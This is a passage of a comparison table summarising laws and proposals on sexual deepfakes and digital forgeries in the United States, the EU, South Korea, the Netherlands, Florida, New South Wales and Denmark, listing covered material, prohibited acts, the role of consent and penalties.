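| United States, TAKE IT DOWN Act | Authentic image or digital forgery of a minor | Publishing it online to degrade the child or arouse someone | None | 3 years |
| United States, DEFIANCE Act (bill) | Digital forgery | Disclosing it, soliciting and receiving it, or making it if harm is likely | Claim requires its absence | Civil damages of $150,000 or $250,000, or actual losses and profits |
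| European Union directive | Sexually explicit deepfake | Making it public, if serious harm is likely | Offence requires its absence | Set by each member state |
| South Korea | Sexually explicit deepfake | Creating it; possessing, buying, saving or watching it | Creation must be against the person's will | 7 years for creation; 3 years for the rest |
| Netherlands | Sexual image of a person | Making or possessing it; distributing it | Offence requires the absence of knowledge or consent; distribution can also depend on awareness of harm | 1 year; 2 years for distribution |
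| Florida | Altered sexual depiction of an identifiable person | Generating or soliciting it; possessing it to promote it maliciously | Offence requires its absence | 5 years |
| New South Wales | Altered or simulated intimate image or audio | Altering or creating it | Offence requires its absence | 3 years |
| Denmark (proposal) | A person's voice and image in deepfakes | Using them without permission | Works like a licence | None; a proposed right, not an offence |
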